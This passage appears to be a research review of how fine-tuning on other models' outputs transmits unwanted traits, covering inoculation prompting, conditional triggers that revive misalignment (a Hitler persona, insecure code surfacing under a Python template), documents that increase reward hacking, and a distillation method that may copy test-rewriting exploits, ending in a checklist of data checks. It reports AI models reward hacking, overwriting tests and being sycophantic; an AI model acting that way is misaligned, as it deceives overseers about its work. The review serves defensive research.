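Inoculation seems to hide an unwanted behavior more than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to identify as Hitler when a question used a special format. Without inoculation, it identified as Hitler in 31% of answers. With the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt.

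Adding the inoculation prompt back raised the rate of the behavior to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the behavior in many runs. The results depended on the wording, and another inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger.

The source of the training answers matters too. The researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against a habit of giving wrong answers to trivia questions, then restored the training instruction and asked unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen's. A student that learns from another model's outputs is in the second case. However, not every model did better when trained on its own answers.

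Diluting bad data can hide a problem in the same way. When 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for the answer in a Python template. Fine-tuning on good examples after the bad data worked better. A model first trained only on insecure code, then on 10,000 good examples, gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time with the template.

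One remedy makes the trigger impossible to type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English instruction with a new token, teach a frozen model the token's meaning, use the token during fine-tuning and delete it before release. The table shows how often three models hard-coded answers to programming problems. The English instruction and new token methods both used additional clean examples.

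| | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-4-31B (%) | OLMo-3.1-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without a request to cheat:* no inoculation | 96.3 | 98.5 | 87.1 |
| English instruction | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| New token | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| *With an English request to cheat:* original model | 31.5 | 96.9 | 40.1 |
| English instruction | 75.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| New token | 29.7 | 73.7 | 10.4 |

Both methods nearly eliminated unrequested cheating. The English instruction left Qwen and OLMo more likely to cheat when asked, and the new token prevented this side effect. Gemma already followed such requests before training, so there was little to prevent. The token didn't help much with sycophancy. Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time with the token, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with the English instruction.

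Africa and Holmes conclude from tests of the model's activations that the behavior is still there and can be triggered by an input that users can't supply. Another option is to attach a removable set of weights that already produces the behavior, train the student with it attached, and then remove it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this suppresses unwanted traits better than prompting on average, though the size of the advantage is uncertain.

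### Documents that describe hacking as acceptable

If an instruction can protect a model during training, putting the same message into its general knowledge beforehand might also protect it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time.

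The documents did not protect against wider misbehavior. The combined misalignment score for runs that had learned to cheat was 0.37–0.55 with the documents and 0.25–0.36 without them. An inoculation prompt kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

The prompted models still learned to cheat on the training problems, because cheating still earned reward. Inoculation during reinforcement learning can stop cheating from spreading into other misbehavior, but the generator's outputs still contain cheats, so anyone who reuses them has to filter them. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in a similar setting, so the protection may depend on the model or the training.

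They explain the failure by saying that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. To test this, they trained the model on documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. After the model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons more often, while learning to cheat without those documents had no such effect. This supports the explanation, but the experiments used one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

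O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a token that had no earlier meaning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a context marked by the token, then on risky advice in that context. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. An ordinary inoculation prompt worked better, and the benefit of the documents didn't carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family.

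Training on documents can also change how often a model hacks. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it. None of the documents demonstrated a hack. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that called Claude prone to it, and fell to 3.5% after training on the others.

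More realistic training afterward removed the increase in the worst behavior, such as overwriting a test, but some smaller effects remained. The document sets contained roughly 90 million and 150 million tokens, so a few stray mentions of hacking probably wouldn't matter much. But a synthetic dataset that repeatedly describes AI systems as cheaters could influence a student even after a filter has removed every actual instance of cheating.

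### Copying only what helps the task

A developer can change how much the student learns from each token instead of changing the prompt. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The student then takes a trial step toward the teacher and writes new answers, which a program checks. The method uses the results to estimate which changes to the weights would raise the task reward $J$.

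If $\theta$ is the student's weights before the trial step, $\theta^+$ its weights afterward, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\ell_t$ the loss from copying the teacher at token $t$, that token's score is

$$I_t=-\eta\,\nabla J(\theta^+)\cdot\nabla \ell_t(\theta).$$

The score is positive when copying the teacher at that token should raise the reward. The method discards the trial step, gives tokens with positive scores more weight and tokens with negative scores less, then takes the real step. A token's weight can become negative, which pushes the student away from the teacher.

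With the same number of training answers, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on six competition math problem sets by 6.5 percentage points over the best alternative. A 4-billion-parameter student gained 2.5 points. On programming problems, the gains were 8.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.4 for OLMo3-7B.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy rather than copied habits, but their formula suggests how training would affect a harmless habit. If an opening compliment has no effect on correctness, its score is about zero and its weight stays near the starting value. The student would copy the compliment as usual if all token weights start at 1, but would learn little from it if they start at 0. The researchers tried both and found that starting at 0 was slower but could give better final results.

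The method also inherits any flaw in the task reward. If rewriting a test receives the full reward, the tokens that begin the rewrite will get positive scores, and the student may copy the exploit faster than it would under ordinary distillation.

### Checks before training on another model's outputs

Someone about to train on another model's outputs can start with the cheapest checks and move to the ones that require training:

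1. Find out which base model, reward and filter produced the data. Because hidden traits pass most strongly between copies of one model, as Tang and colleagues found, a student from another family is usually safer for fine-tuning on text, though less so for on-policy distillation.

2. Read the highest-scoring outputs and count recurring words, openings and formats. Compare the counts with the generator's outputs before reward tuning if they are available. Reading the top-scoring samples is how researchers found the placeholder exploit in *Debate as Reward*.

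3. Compare a sample of the accepted answers with the truth, and include plenty of hard problems. If 1.2% of the answers are cheats, as in the data that Khalifa and colleagues used, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 30% of the time, and it takes about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

4. Inspect the reasoning as well as the answers. GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat more from honest programs whose reasoning dwelt on the tests. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about synthetic records of AI agents at work, in which a tendency to misbehave can survive the removal of harmful actions.

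5. Before on-policy distillation, have the teacher score a sample of the student's own writing, and fine-tune the student first if repetitive answers come out on top. Two larger teachers led to a collapse like the one that Cui and colleagues traced to such scores, so choosing a stronger teacher isn't a substitute for this check.

6. Train a small pilot model and test it on real data. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures looked nearly perfect until it faced photographs. For a classifier or reward model, also run the edit test on suspected artifacts. For a student, use a judge unrelated to the teacher, since judges can favor their own students.

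7. Test the pilot with prompts that resemble the training data, including its system prompts and formats. Dubiński and colleagues' diluted models looked almost perfectly aligned until the prompt asked for a Python template.

8. If reinforcement learning will follow, do a short trial run and check the results with something better than the training reward. Khalifa and colleagues' students seemed honest until reinforcement learning began. If the trial reveals a bad habit and you correct the reward, repeat the run and measure other habits too, since the correction may feed another bias, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did.
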